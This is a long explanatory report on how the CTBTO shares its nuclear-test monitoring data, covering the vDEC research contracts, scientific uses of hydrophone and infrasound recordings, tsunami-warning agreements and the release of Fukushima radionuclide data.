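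Sixteen years of nearly continuous sound would be hard to collect without the CTBTO's hydrophones. *Fin whale (Balaenoptera physalus) migration in Australian waters using passive acoustic monitoring* combines CTBTO recordings with others from battery-powered devices that Australian researchers placed at seven sites between 2009 and 2017. The batteries lasted 10 to 12 months, so researchers had to keep returning to sea. To save power and storage, the devices recorded for only 5 or 7.5 minutes in every 15. They took 6,000 readings a second, so they captured high-pitched sounds much better than the CTBTO's hydrophones, but the length of the record matters more for studying fin whales, which make low-pitched calls and migrate over thousands of kilometres.

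The same hydrophones can help measure ocean temperature. Sound travels faster in warmer water, and earthquakes under the sea floor send out sound that crosses whole ocean basins. If two similar earthquakes happen in the same place a few years apart and the sound of the second arrives sooner, the water along the path has probably warmed. *Vertical-slice ocean tomography with seismic waves* (2023) applies this idea. All its seismic data came from a public archive and its code is online, but access to the hydrophone recordings required a signed confidentiality agreement.

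When the Hunga Tonga–Hunga Haʻapai volcano erupted in January 2022, all 53 stations in the infrasound network registered it, which had never happened before (CTBTO, 2023). The network's largest event until then, the meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, had registered at 20 stations, one of them 15,000 kilometres away in Antarctica. A CTBTO specialist told Oleson that the sound reached Alaska three times as it travelled round the planet. CTBTO staff and the National Data Centres could see these recordings without a contract, but university researchers outside those centres had to apply for access.

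Smaller meteors are also useful to study, because cameras can record their positions and microphones can record their sound. *Cross-Validation of Infrasound Detections and Fireball Observations from the Global Fireball Observatory* (2026) compares IMS infrasound with observations from a network of automatic cameras in Australia, the United States and elsewhere. Such a comparison can show how reliably infrasound stations detect and locate an explosion in the upper atmosphere, which is close to what the IMS is for. The paper credits Geoscience Australia, a government agency, with guidance on acquiring and processing the data, a kind of help that not every applicant has.

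Other projects have studied the Earth's interior, differences between earthquakes and man-made events, and the accuracy of the weather models that trace radioactive material, according to Haralabus, Kusmierczyk-Michulec and Iezzi. Many of the published examples depend on hydrophones or infrasound. Seismologists can often download recordings from other networks, including many of the CTBTO's own auxiliary stations, but the 2011 conference report found very few infrasound or underwater stations outside the IMS that could add to the IMS's data on a suspicious event. vDEC and its restrictions therefore matter most to scientists who use infrasound or underwater recordings, because they have the fewest alternatives.

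### How many people use it

vDEC's 28 contracts at the end of 2025 covered 60 users, about two for each contract out of the three that the rules allow. The users were in 13 countries, so fewer than one member state in ten had any. By comparison, more than 2,100 people attended the CTBTO science conference in September 2025. Many of them worked for governments and had no need of vDEC, but the gap is still large.

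Sixty is therefore a low estimate of how many scientists outside the secretariat use the data. It leaves out researchers at National Data Centres, university staff nominated by a government, and everyone whose contract has ended. It may also leave out some current team members, if the CTBTO counts only the people named in the contract.

Trends are harder to establish. The CTBTO reported signing "several" new contracts in 2025 but gave no number. At a 2018 conference, its staff presented statistics on all contracts since 2011. Kusmierczyk-Michulec, Phiri and colleagues (2023) did so again in *CTBTO Virtual Data Exploitation Centre (VDEC) as a Way to Access Data*, but neither published abstract contains a total. There also seems to be no public count of the papers produced using vDEC. The secretariat could easily count them, since its procedures entitle it to a copy of each.

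The CTBTO does not appear to publish how many applications it refuses, so 28 contracts could mean that the secretariat turns many people away or that few people apply. The second explanation is more likely, because the CTBTO advertises the scheme at its conferences and in brochures, which would be odd if it had more applicants than it wanted. Many researchers have probably never heard of vDEC, or would rather use data they can download the same day.

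### What the CTBTO gets in return

The data centre can benefit from sharing its data. Randy Bell, then its director, told Oleson in 2015 that the sharing was not "some sort of altruism or feel-good exercise". Whale calls are noise to an analyst looking for explosions, so if a biologist finds a better way to pick them out of the recordings, the data centre can use the same method to remove them, or to search for smaller explosions.

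CTBTO staff also argue that outside users improve the data. *CTBTO International Monitoring System Data for Science* (2018) makes the general claim that the data get better as more scientists examine them. This is plausible, because a biologist who goes through sixteen years of sound from one hydrophone will notice a faulty clock or a missing month that a duty analyst, who deals with one day at a time, might miss. Still, the CTBTO's published summaries give no examples of faults that outsiders found, and vDEC's conditions include no request to report any.

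The claim about methods has much better evidence. NET-VISA, the program that member states' experts accepted in 2025 as the new starting point for the analysts, had an early trial on the vDEC platform. Le Bras and a colleague, both at the CTBTO, ran the project with two computer scientists from the University of California, Berkeley, including Stuart Russell. They gave NET-VISA the signals that the stations had detected during one week of March 2009, then compared its list of events and the existing software's list with the one the analysts had produced by hand.

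The analysts had found 832 events that week. The existing software had caught about 70% of them and NET-VISA caught about 87%, which cut the number of missed events from roughly 250 to 105. The improvement was smallest for the largest events, since the existing software already found most of those. Between magnitudes 3 and 4, where most of the events fell, the share caught rose from 66.5% to 86.4%. If anything, the comparison favored the existing software, because the analysts had started from its list of events and so were more likely to confirm what was on it.

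Le Bras and colleagues also compared the lists with earthquake catalogues from denser national and regional networks, with more mixed results. The catalogue for the continental United States had 33 events. The analysts had listed four events, all of which matched the catalogue, while NET-VISA listed 35, of which only seven matched. In Central Asia, NET-VISA found 50 of the 101 catalogued events and the analysts found 35, but NET-VISA listed 166 events in total, compared with the analysts' 74. The program thus found more small earthquakes but also listed many more events that the catalogues did not confirm, which somebody would have to check.

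A program that learns from past earthquakes might also overlook an explosion in a place where earthquakes are rare. The team checked this on North Korea's nuclear test of May 2009, after training the program on earlier data. NET-VISA located the explosion and linked it to signals from 53 stations, compared with 39 for the old software.

This trial shows that outsiders can improve the CTBTO's core work, but it does not quite prove Bell's point. The CTBTO sponsored the project and its staff took part, so it was the kind of work the contractor policy was meant for. Nobody seems to have documented a case in which the data centre's software adopted a method from whale research or climate science, though it may well have happened, and the fireball study could produce something useful for infrasound. It is reasonable to expect that opening the data to researchers in other fields would also help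 the CTBTO, but so far only the benefit from computer scientists who work on detection has been measured.

Member states also have a diplomatic reason for the scheme. Governments have more incentive to keep paying for the network when they see their scientists using it. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, said in 2015 that monitoring nuclear tests was not a priority for many developing countries, so the organization had to show them other benefits. *Nuclear monitoring body urges scientists to use its data* (2015), a SciDev.Net news article, quotes a seismologist in Madagascar who credits the country's two IMS stations with a "big jump" in local science. Most of that benefit came from hosting stations and training staff rather than from vDEC contracts.

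### What the limits cost science

The most obvious drawback is that readers cannot check a result immediately. *Seismic and acoustic signals from the 2014 'Interstellar Meteor'* (2024) re-examined the evidence for a fireball near Papua New Guinea that other researchers had attributed to an object from outside the solar system, and disputed their account of where it fell. Critics can download the seismic data, earthquake bulletin and satellite measurements that the paper used. But the paper states that the terms of sharing prevent the release of the IMS recordings, and it refers readers to vDEC. Researchers who disagree with the paper must therefore find an institution willing to sign a contract before they can test the part of the analysis that relies on those recordings.

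Many journals now expect authors to make their data public, but they usually accept an explanation when somebody else owns the data and restricts access. The meteor, whale and ocean studies were all published with a note about where to request the data. The conflict with open-data rules is therefore milder than it seems and causes authors little trouble. It mostly affects readers, and how much it affects them depends on how good the note is. The ocean study explains that readers need to sign a confidentiality agreement. The fin whale study links to a CTBTO page about distributing data to member states, which is not much help to a reader who works for a university.

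The contract terms hinder machine-learning research more, although it was the original reason for vDEC. Another program in the 2011 trials, also from Berkeley, sorted the events on the automatic list into real and false ones. It was right more than 80% of the time when trained on recent data, and it did better with a month of training data than with a week. But when the team trained it on data from one period and tested it on another, its performance fell by 25 to 30%, apparently because the CTBTO had added stations in between. A program like this needs a lot of data, and new data whenever the network changes, so a contract that supplies the minimum for one study, within fixed dates, suits it poorly.

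Researchers also like to compare their methods on a shared dataset that anyone can download. Nobody can build one from raw IMS recordings under the present rules, so everyone taking part in a comparison would need a separate contract for the same data.

The rules do not mention trained models. They allow a team to publish research outcomes, and a team could argue that a model is one. But models sometimes memorize parts of their training data, so publishing one could amount to redistribution. The risk seems small for a program that learns to recognize earthquakes from a few measurements per signal, and larger for a big model trained on the recordings themselves. The original plan for vDEC avoided the problem because outsiders would have run their programs on the CTBTO's computers and left the data there. The current web page describes access to data but does not mention this arrangement.

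Scientists in countries that have not signed the treaty have the most difficulty getting data. Their governments have no right to it and cannot nominate users. vDEC's published conditions do not expressly exclude these scientists, but applicants must declare their nationality, which may affect whether a request is approved. In 2015 the CTBTO hoped that researchers from such countries would "seek partners" who could help them get some of the data. A partner cannot simply pass on the recordings, so the researcher would have to join the contract or work only with the partner's results.

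India and Pakistan matter most here. Both have many seismologists, and both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Of the roughly 1,000 people who registered for the CTBTO's 2015 conference, nine were from India and 12 from Pakistan. Zerbo had written in an Indian newspaper that year that scientific cooperation could build familiarity and trust, and might lead India to join the exchange of data. Eleven years later, neither country has signed the treaty. Such limited cooperation was unlikely to persuade either government to sign, because each ties its decision to the other's, but keeping their scientists out has not persuaded them either.

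### Publishing something other than the recordings

Researchers can get round part of the problem by publishing what they have extracted from the data. The whale biologists could release a table with the time and loudness of every call they detected. A second team could use it without a contract to look for seasonal patterns or test a different statistical method. But it could not use the table to find calls that the first team's program had missed. Outsiders face the same limitation with the IDC's own bulletins.

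The most ambitious example comes from Germany's Federal Institute for Geosciences and Natural Resources, which runs the German National Data Centre. It reprocessed the recordings of 53 IMS infrasound stations from 2003 to 2020 and put the results online. Hupe and colleagues described them in the journal *Earth System Science Data* in 2022. The institute sorted the sounds into four frequency bands. For each station and band, the files give the main directions from which sound arrived, in steps of 5 to 30 minutes, along with measurements of the signals. Anyone can use the data to follow an active volcano or to study how winds high in the atmosphere bend sound.

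The German files summarize repeated signals, so a single short explosion could be hard to find in them, and researchers can't use them to test new detection methods. For studying volcanoes and ocean noise, they may be better than the recordings because the institute has already done the difficult processing. Their publication is also evidence about the reasons for secrecy, because a member state released eighteen years of results from stations all over the world, including stations in other countries, and no government objected loudly.

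The 2011 conference report proposed instead filling vDEC with recordings from IMS stations that the CTBTO would obtain from other sources. The report predicted that, besides recordings from the auxiliary stations that were already open, the CTBTO would get recordings from most of the seismic arrays through arrangements with the host countries, most of which allowed open access. Researchers would then have had a close imitation of the seismic network and needed no permission to publish.

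The archive was a sound practical idea because it respected each host's choice and required no decision from member states about the rest of the data, though there is something absurd about an organization collecting its own stations' data from others to escape its own rules. The CTBTO does not seem to have built it. The archive would have done little for the users who depend most on vDEC, since few hydrophone and infrasound recordings were available from anyone else.

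## Sharing data in emergencies: the 2004 tsunami and Fukushima

A research contract takes weeks to arrange, which is too long for a tsunami warning. Member states have allowed faster routes for emergencies, each after a disaster showed the need. Tsunami warning centres now get seismic and underwater recordings within minutes, and other international organizations have received radionuclide data since the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. The public gets these bodies' warnings and advice, but sees the measurements only if a government publishes them.

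### The tsunami decision

The Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004 killed more than 230,000 people. According to Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Releases Test Ban Monitoring Data for Tsunami Warning*, 78 IMS stations detected the earthquake, and the CTBTO sent the data in near-real time to subscribing member states, including Indonesia and Thailand. India also suffered heavily, but it had not signed the treaty, so it had no right to the data.

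Secrecy explains only part of the failure to warn people. Indonesia and Thailand had data, but their National Data Centres existed to look for nuclear tests, and the Indian Ocean had no regional warning system that they could alert. The Vienna centre's first automatic event list comes an hour after an event, which is too late for the nearest coasts. A warning centre therefore needs the recordings themselves and staff on duty who can interpret them.

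Governments had been discussing wider uses of the data for years. At workshops in London, Berlin and the Hungarian town of Sopron, they considered using infrasound to warn aircraft of volcanic eruptions and seismic data to direct relief after earthquakes. Almost nothing came of these discussions. The main concession was a 2002 decision to give seismological data, but only old data, to the International Seismological Centre.

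The Commission held a special session on 4 March 2005, within ten weeks of the tsunami. It instructed the secretariat to find out which data would be useful to warning organizations recognized by UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, and allowed it to send them data as a test (decision reproduced in CTBTO 2005). This was the first time the CTBTO had shared current data with anyone outside the signatory states.

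Even then, several governments objected. Some argued that the treaty promises the data to "all states-parties" and so excludes everyone else. Others, including the United States, replied that the treaty does not forbid giving data to other organizations. China and Israel had been cautious about confidentiality but did not oppose the release. Some members also worried that the CTBTO would gradually become a disaster agency, or that a continuous service would make the network look operational before the treaty was in force.

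Brazil and Argentina objected that a round-the-clock service would give the United States even more of the treaty's benefits and less reason to ratify. The US Senate had voted against ratification in 1999, yet the United States was one of the main users of the data. Most other members were unconvinced, and one Western diplomat called it "the wrong issue to play politics with". There was also the cost, which a confidential secretariat paper put at a minimum of $250,000 a year for recordings from some of the stations. The CTBTO's budget that year was $105 million.

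Only the argument about confidentiality concerned the sensitivity of the data. The other objections were about the organization's purpose, its legal position and its leverage over the United States, so a government could raise them even if the recordings were harmless. This probably helps explain why years of talks had achieved so little.

According to CTBTO (2006), the warning organizations in the trial confirmed that the data helped them identify dangerous earthquakes and issue warnings faster. Scoop's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission concludes session* (2006) reports that the Commission approved a regular service at its session of 13 to 17 November 2006. This was almost two years after the tsunami, even though the data were already flowing and nobody opposed this use in principle.

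### What a warning centre agrees to

The secretariat signs the same basic contract with each centre. Under CTBTO's *Standard Agreement on the Provision of Data for Tsunami Warning Purposes* (2007), the centre may use the data only for tsunami warning. It must keep them strictly confidential and not pass them on, though it can issue public warnings based on them. Its scientists need written permission to publish a study in which the data are recognizable. The duty of confidentiality continues after the agreement ends.

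The CTBTO provides the data free of charge and "as is", takes no responsibility for their quality or timeliness, and gives priority to monitoring nuclear tests. According to the agreement, it also does not have staff on duty around the clock. The centre therefore has to run its own analysis at all hours and treat the CTBTO's stations as an addition to its other sources.

The secretariat can include the primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations in an agreement on the Commission's behalf, but the host country of an auxiliary seismic station has to consent, either in advance for all centres or case by case. The agreement lasts only until the treaty enters into force, when the first conference of states parties may decide whether to continue it.

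UNESCO must approve each centre. The 2006 decision does not require the centre's country to have signed the treaty, but every participating country so far has, and the CTBTO describes the centres as designated by its member states. India, whose exclusion in 2004 was the most obvious argument for sharing, remains outside the scheme, though it can build up its own sources and receive warnings from other centres.

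Warning centres have taken up the data gradually. According to the CTBTO, organizations in Australia, Japan, Malaysia and the United States were receiving data by June 2008, and eight centres were by April 2011. CTBTO's *Tsunami Early Warning* now lists 23 centres in 22 countries. The latest agreement is Peru's, from December 2025. In announcing it, the CTBTO still stressed the "core mission of monitoring for nuclear tests", so the old worry about drifting into disaster work may persist.

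The CTBTO itself puts the time gained at up to three minutes compared with some other sources. That can matter a great deal to people on a beach near the earthquake, but it makes little difference across an ocean. The gain in each case depends on what other stations the centre can use, and nobody seems to have published an average or an estimate of lives saved.

The arrangement had its largest test on 11 March 2011, when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan. Japanese authorities told the CTBTO that its data had helped them issue warnings within a few minutes. Japan has its own dense seismic network, so the CTBTO's contribution there is hard to isolate. Its contribution may be clearer further out in the Pacific, where the hydroacoustic station at Wake Island recorded both the rupture of the sea floor and the wave passing overhead.

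### The first samples from Takasaki

The tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, which began to release radioactive material on 12 March. The nearest IMS radionuclide station, at Takasaki, about 200 kilometres to the south-west, had one machine that collected particles on a filter and another that collected xenon gas. Stoehlker, Nikkinen and Gheddou, who all worked for the CTBTO, describe in detail what happened there in *Detection of Radionuclides Emitted During the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2011).

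Each sample takes the particle sampler three days, and preliminary results start to reach Vienna about 50 hours after sampling begins, so nobody there could expect to know on 12 March what was in the air that day.

The Takasaki station first detected the accident while measuring a clean filter. Contaminated air had entered the building by then, and the detector picked up caesium, iodine and tellurium from that air and from its own shielding. The result proved that the plume had reached Takasaki, but the concentrations calculated from it were meaningless. This delay between sampling and measurement probably also explains why CTBTO accounts variously date the first detection to 12, 13 and 15 March. Sampling began on the 12th and ended on the 13th, and the measurement would have finished on the 15th.

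Power cuts then disabled the detector by stopping its cooling. The station never measured the sample from 14 to 15 March, although the operator's hand-held meter showed it was the most radioactive of all. When Stoehlker and colleagues wrote their paper, the sample was still at Takasaki because transport regulations prohibited sending it to a laboratory.

The first usable sample ended on 16 March. The detector measured it for only about an hour and was not yet working at full precision. It found 15 becquerels of iodine-131 in each cubic metre of air, where one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. The station can normally detect as little as a few millionths of a becquerel. A day later the iodine level was about 270 times lower. The xenon level exceeded the range the xenon machine could measure, and the gas then lingered in the detector, so later readings were only estimates.

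These problems are a fair reason for some caution about instant publication. Anyone who downloaded the first result without the analysts' comments would have found exact-looking concentrations for a sample that contained nothing. But the CTBTO sent the same results to more than 100 member states, many with few specialists, and dealt with the problem by attaching comments that it could also have given the public.

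### Following the plume

The secretariat ran a weather model every day to predict which stations the plume would reach next. Stoehlker and colleagues explain that the secretariat did not know at first how much the plant was releasing, so the model assumed a steady release equal in total to that from a one-kiloton nuclear test in the atmosphere. The model also ignored radioactive decay and the washing out of particles by rain. It was meant to show where the plume would go and when, not to estimate concentrations.

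The plume reached the stations later in March, much as predicted. The dates below come mainly from the CTBTO's running account, with some from the two scientific agencies that published the most about the release.

| Date in 2011 | At the plant and the stations | Outside the member governments |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Earthquake and tsunami; about 140 IMS seismic stations record the shaking | Tsunami centres use the recordings for their warnings |
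| 12–15 March | The release begins; Takasaki detects it, then loses power; the plume reaches eastern Russia | Nobody outside has a regular source of IMS radionuclide data |
| 16–18 March | First usable sample at Takasaki; the plume reaches the US west coast | Austria publishes forecast maps; the secretariat starts sharing data with two UN bodies |
| 20–26 March | The plume crosses North America, reaches Iceland on 23 March and then spreads across the northern hemisphere | Austria publishes an estimate of the total release on 22 March, and France on 23 March |
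| 12–13 April | The CTBTO reports traces in the southern hemisphere, including Australia and Fiji | Japanese authorities publish a similar estimate of the release |

By mid-June, about 1,600 samples had contained material from Fukushima. Levels outside Japan were far too low to harm health, and levels at every station except Takasaki had returned to normal.

Tibor Tóth, then head of the CTBTO, said that the forecasts had proved 95 percent accurate. The organization explains that the material mostly reached stations within hours of the predicted time, so the figure seems to concern arrival times. The CTBTO does not appear to have published the calculation. The forecasts could get the timing right even if the quantities were badly wrong. The model assumed a total release of about 10¹⁶ becquerels, but Austrian scientists soon estimated that the plant had released 40 times that amount in iodine-131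 alone.

The measurements also gave outsiders clues about the state of the reactors. Stoehlker and colleagues concluded from the tellurium-132, which escapes from fuel only above 1,000 degrees, that the fuel had been damaged soon after the earthquake. Early traces of niobium and ruthenium pointed to a meltdown. But in the first week Lars-Erik De Geer, the Swedish radionuclide specialist, told Butler that the data did not yet show one, because he saw no high levels of elements such as zirconium and barium.

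De Geer had only a few days of data, some of it spoiled, and Butler noted that the assessment might change. His error still shows that access to data does not guarantee a correct reading, even by one of the best-qualified people in the field. It also shows how much early public understanding depended on which specialist a journalist could reach. If more people had been able to see the same numbers, somebody might have caught the other signs sooner, though the first samples were so poor that this is far from certain.

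### How the information got out

In the week after the earthquake in Japan, Nature reported that the CTBTO was sending detailed radionuclide data to governments every day but could not release them to the public. The secretariat had no mandate to do so because member states had never agreed to let it monitor nuclear accidents. According to Butler, it could release radionuclide data about nuclear tests. The restriction therefore depended on the organization's official purpose and had little to do with how sensitive the data were.

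Austria was the first to find a way around it. Its weather service, ZAMG, runs the Austrian National Data Centre and so had full access. Gerhard Wotawa, who managed ZAMG's response, describes it in CTBTO (2011), an anniversary issue of the organization's magazine. ZAMG had its forecasting model ready before pictures of the first explosion at the plant reached Vienna on the morning of 12 March. It put its maps on its website, along with relevant information from the CTBTO.

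The decision to publish was apparently easy. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Nuclear knowledge* (2013), Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian foreign ministry's director for disarmament, recalled a "very short discussion". Neither he nor Wotawa describes asking the other member states first, though it was unclear whether they had the legal right to publish. Visitors downloaded a few terabytes a day from ZAMG's site. Most were in Japan, followed by the United States and then Austria.

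On 22 March, ZAMG became the first institute to publish an estimate of how much radioactive material had escaped. It worked backwards from the concentrations at Takasaki and made a second estimate using data from the IMS station in Sacramento, California. The results were about 4 × 10¹⁷ becquerels of iodine-131 and 4 × 10¹⁶ of caesium-137 over the first few days. Wotawa also concluded that large releases must have begun by 12 March, earlier than the plant's operator had first reported, because the material could not otherwise have reached California so soon.

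Germany followed Austria and decided to release analyses based on IMS data. Visits to the website of its Federal Office for Radiation Protection had risen from about 30,000 a day to more than a million, and people in Europe were buying iodine tablets they did not need. The office regularly posted IMS readings beside those from its own stations, and its head of radiation protection, Wolfgang Weiss, called the public response very positive.

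The Philippine Nuclear Research Institute published measurements from the IMS station at Tanay, near Manila. This was perhaps the least controversial of the releases, since the station was in the Philippines and measured the country's own air. News media in Vietnam regularly reported the measurements, although Vietnam's own government had access to the whole network.

The CTBTO announced that it had begun giving data and analysis reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the World Health Organization (WHO), in response to requests made on 17 March 2011. AFP's *Nuclear specialists share Japan radioactivity data* (2011) reported this on 18 March and noted that people had been calling for the readings. A year later Denis Flory, the IAEA's head of nuclear safety, said that his agency had received CTBTO data within the first hour of the accident. That is hard to reconcile with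 the dates, since the radioactive release had not started then. He may have meant the seismic data.

In the same announcement, the CTBTO said it was also granting access to more scientific institutions as interest grew. It counted more than 1,200 institutions in March and 1,300 in April. Weiss gives nearly the same number for individual authorized users, so it is unclear whether the CTBTO was counting institutions or accounts. Either way, the rise suggests that the CTBTO could widen access quickly through existing channels, without a new policy.

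The CTBTO's press office also answered reporters' questions. By the organization's own count, over 600 news outlets cited its data in the days after the accident began. Peter Rickwood wrote warmly about this effort in Columbia Journalism Review. He had worked in the press office during the crisis, so his account is well informed but hardly neutral.

### Readings, maps and forecasts

The public received several different kinds of information, although people often described all of it as the release of CTBTO data. The raw data from a radionuclide station are its gamma-ray spectra. Specialists use these to calculate *readings*, the concentration of each substance at each station on each day. A *map* of the plume usually comes from a weather model and may contain no measurements. A *forecast* extends the map a few days ahead.

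Much of what people saw on television was of the last two kinds. The CTBTO had made its animations for member states, but broadcasters around the world showed them. Rickwood wrote that ZAMG "posted the CTBTO data" on its website, whereas Butler's report at the time described plans for summary reports and forecasts. Germany and the Philippines published actual readings. No government appears to have published the spectra.

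Outside scientists could use the German readings to test whether a forecast had correctly predicted when the plume would arrive. But without the spectra, they could not check whether the analysts had identified the substances correctly, which was in doubt for the damaged samples from Takasaki.

People can also be misled by correct readings. The IMS catches particles on filters, but most of the iodine from Fukushima was gas, which passes through them. Stoehlker and colleagues could estimate the missing part because an informal European network called the Ring of Five had equipment that traps iodine gas, and it found that gas made up about 77% of the total. Anyone who took the IMS figure as the total iodine in the air would have underestimated it by a factor of about four. This is a reason to publish an explanation with the data and to let people combine the data with measurements from other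 sources.

The CTBTO was one of several sources of data. The European network had more than 150 samplers, and many countries ran their own stations. The IMS was more valuable over the Pacific and in regions with few other detectors. It was also valuable because all its stations measured in a comparable way.

### The calls for release in June 2011

About 800 people attended a CTBTO science conference in Vienna from 8 to 10 June 2011. By then the emergency outside Japan was over, and the debate had moved from reassuring the public to research. In a Nature news report, *Researchers call for nuclear data release*, Brumfiel (2011) described Weiss's campaign to open the Fukushima data to scientists. Weiss hoped to persuade member states to approve new rules within the following weeks and months.

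Weiss was well placed to make the case because he had advised the German government during the treaty negotiations and set up Germany's IMS radionuclide station. He also had an interest in the outcome, since he chaired the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which wanted to use the data. The committee's 1958 and 1962 reports on fallout had prepared the ground for the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, so he could argue that open science about radiation had helped arms control before.

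His main argument was that outside research would improve the network's own monitoring. One puzzle involved xenon, a gas the network measures in four forms with half-lives from about nine hours to twelve days. An explosion makes all four at once, while a reactor builds them up over time, so their proportions can show which produced the gas. The proportions measured after Fukushima looked unusual, either because scientists did not understand reactor physics well enough or because the equipment was wrongly calibrated.

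If the expected proportions for a reactor are wrong, or the equipment is miscalibrated, analysts trying to detect tests might mistake a reactor for a bomb or a bomb for a reactor. Miscalibration is an obvious possibility at Takasaki, because the gas had overwhelmed the equipment there. Comparing measurements from many stations, including those outside the IMS, would help. *Scientific Advances in CTBT Monitoring and Verification*, CTBTO's report of the conference, includes xenon measurements from a non-IMS station in Washington State.

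Weiss also wanted to know why the material had crossed into the southern hemisphere so quickly. Air mixes slowly between the hemispheres, so an unexpectedly fast crossing could reveal a flaw in the models the CTBTO uses to find the source of a release.

Gavin Schmidt, a climate modeller at NASA, saw uses for the data beyond nuclear monitoring. Climate researchers track short-lived radioactive forms of elements such as beryllium to study how layers of the atmosphere mix. IMS stations routinely measure beryllium-7, and its familiar level serves as a check that their equipment is working. Years of ordinary readings would therefore interest climate researchers and raise few of the worries about accidents or tests, but they would stay closed if only emergency data were opened.

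Nature followed the news report on 15 June with an editorial about radiation monitoring, titled *Full transparency* (2011). Wotawa made a similar appeal in the CTBTO's magazine that September. He argued that people now find missing data more disturbing than data they can see, and that ZAMG's data release had caused neither panic nor international complications. Wotawa had run the release himself and was unlikely to criticize it, but Weiss reported much the same from Germany.

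Weiss proposed that the CTBTO supply a daily picture of the radioactive material in the air and forecasts of where it was going, and that health and radiation agencies explain what the figures meant for people. This would have answered the objection that the CTBTO has no expertise in public health, and the organization would not have had to tell parents in California whether to keep their children indoors.

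Lassina Zerbo, then director of the data centre, thought the accident might lead to wider access, as the tsunami had. But he told Brumfiel that member states would have to decide, because the secretariat acts on their instructions. The rules did prevent the secretariat from opening the archive on its own, though it was free to urge governments to open it. CTBTO staff at the time spoke mostly about the usefulness of sharing data with other agencies.

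### Accidents and suspected tests

Kmentt, whose government had been the quickest to publish, said that releasing the relevant data after an accident was a "no brainer" but that data about a suspected nuclear test needed secrecy.

The distinction makes political sense. Everybody knew where the material from Fukushima came from, and Japan had already admitted the accident, so publishing a reading from Takasaki accused nobody. Publishing a xenon reading after an unexplained tremor might imply that a country had tested a nuclear weapon, and a government that would tolerate publication after an accident could well object. Kmentt's rule would let the Commission agree on accidents without deciding whether to publish data on suspected tests.

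Kmentt's rule is harder to apply when a station detects something and nobody knows the cause. The detector produces the same kind of spectrum for a reactor accident as for a nuclear test. Sometimes the isotopes in the sample identify the source. A large amount of caesium-134 points to a reactor, because it builds up there and a nuclear test produces very little of it. Xenon alone can be ambiguous for weeks. Somebody would have to decide which kind of event it was before applying the rule, and the treaty leaves that judgement to states, which may disagree.

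Delayed release would suit the unclear cases better. The monitoring body could have held Weiss's puzzling xenon readings for some months, while releasing readings from a declared accident such as Fukushima at once.

### What changed after the accident

Governments mostly chose to improve sharing between organizations. In 2012 the CTBTO joined the Inter-Agency Committee on Radiological and Nuclear Emergencies, which was set up after Chernobyl and is coordinated by the IAEA. According to the CTBTO's *Nuclear Emergency Response*, the committee's members keep a joint plan for handling accidents, and the CTBTO contributes its readings and its forecasts of where radioactive material will travel.

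The CTBTO and the IAEA added a bilateral arrangement on 30 June 2016. According to CTBTO (2016), the organization's role in an emergency is to supply real-time measurements of particles and noble gases, including confirmation that a station has found nothing. Such confirmation is useful because a health agency facing rumours of a radioactive cloud can calm people much more easily if it can point to a clean sample taken nearby.

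These steps formalized what the secretariat had improvised in a few days in 2011. They took five years, longer than the tsunami agreements, although the data were already reaching the IAEA. In CTBTO's *One year after Fukushima* (2012), Flory said that the IAEA had permanent access to the data, and a WHO director called the data crucial to the health information that the WHO gave the public. Japan contributed more than $730,000 to improve the CTBTO's forecasting.

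No later decision seems to have opened radionuclide data to the public or to scientists in general. The new rules that Weiss hoped would come within months do not appear to have followed, and researchers without a government account still normally get data through vDEC contracts for individual studies. In another accident, the IAEA and WHO would have the readings from the start, but the public would still depend on what those agencies or its own government chose to release.

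As in the tsunami arrangement, a specialized body receives the data, keeps them largely to itself and gives the public a conclusion. This works well for a tsunami because people on the coast need to know only whether to evacuate, and they find out within hours whether the warning was right. Advice about radiation is harder for the public to judge because the effects of exposure may take decades to appear. People may also have reason to distrust the authority that issues the advice.

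### What the delay cost

The delay probably had little effect on health outside Japan, where radiation levels were harmless, but it may have added to public anxiety. Readings from the CTBTO in the first week might have discouraged some people from buying iodine tablets, though many would have been no more willing to believe an organization in Vienna than their own government. Austria's maps were also online within days, so the public had some information.

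In Japan, where the stakes were much higher, thousands of people fled north along the path of the plume, and critics accused the government of withholding information that could have kept them out of it. The evacuees needed local measurements and detailed local forecasts, most of which the CTBTO could not have supplied. Its nearest station was 200 kilometres away in another direction, and for most of the first few days the station was contaminated or had no power. Japan's government, as a member state, had the CTBTO's data in any case.

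Secrecy more clearly harmed independent scrutiny. ZAMG published its estimate of the release three weeks before the Japanese authorities published theirs. The public had that early check because Austria chose to share what it knew. France published a similar estimate a day later, so Austria's silence alone would have made less difference. But if every government had waited for the Commission to agree on a rule, people would have depended on the plant's operator and the Japanese government for much longer.

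Later research shows why such checks mattered. Nature's *Fallout forensics hike radiation toll* reports a study in which the atmospheric scientist Andreas Stohl and colleagues combined measurements from around the world. They concluded that the plant had released far more radiation than the Japanese government had stated, and thought that pools of spent fuel had contributed much of the caesium. Both findings were provisional, since the study was still a draft open for review, but nobody could have attempted the study with data from Japan alone.

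The effect on science is harder to judge. Watt and Kalinowski (2017) found around 100 scientific publications that used IMS data on Fukushima directly or quoted results from them. Many estimated the size of the release, while others reconstructed the accident or studied its environmental effects. That is a respectable number for six years, and the restrictions clearly did not prevent research. But the count includes papers that only cited a figure as well as those that analysed the data, and Kalinowski worked for the CTBTO.

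Nobody can count the papers that scientists without access would have written if they had had it. A comparison with a similar accident whose data were fully open might give some idea, but there has been none. It is also unclear how many of the 100 publications came from researchers who already had accounts through their governments. If most did, the total is better evidence of the data's value than of how easily an outsider could get them.

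Austria, Germany and the Philippines published information from the network during the Fukushima crisis, and no host is known to have withdrawn a station in response. The CTBTO had 182 member states in September 2011 and has 188 now. This is some evidence about the risks of openness, but the releases concerned an accident that Japan had acknowledged. They are weak evidence of how governments would react if a neighbour published readings that seemed to expose a secret test.

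## Disputed tests and unexplained signals

When a signal might come from a secret nuclear test, the secretariat usually tells the public what the network recorded and leaves governments to judge the cause. After the United States accused China in February 2026 of conducting a secret test, the secretariat issued two statements within eleven days that many readers struggled to reconcile.

### North Korea's declared tests

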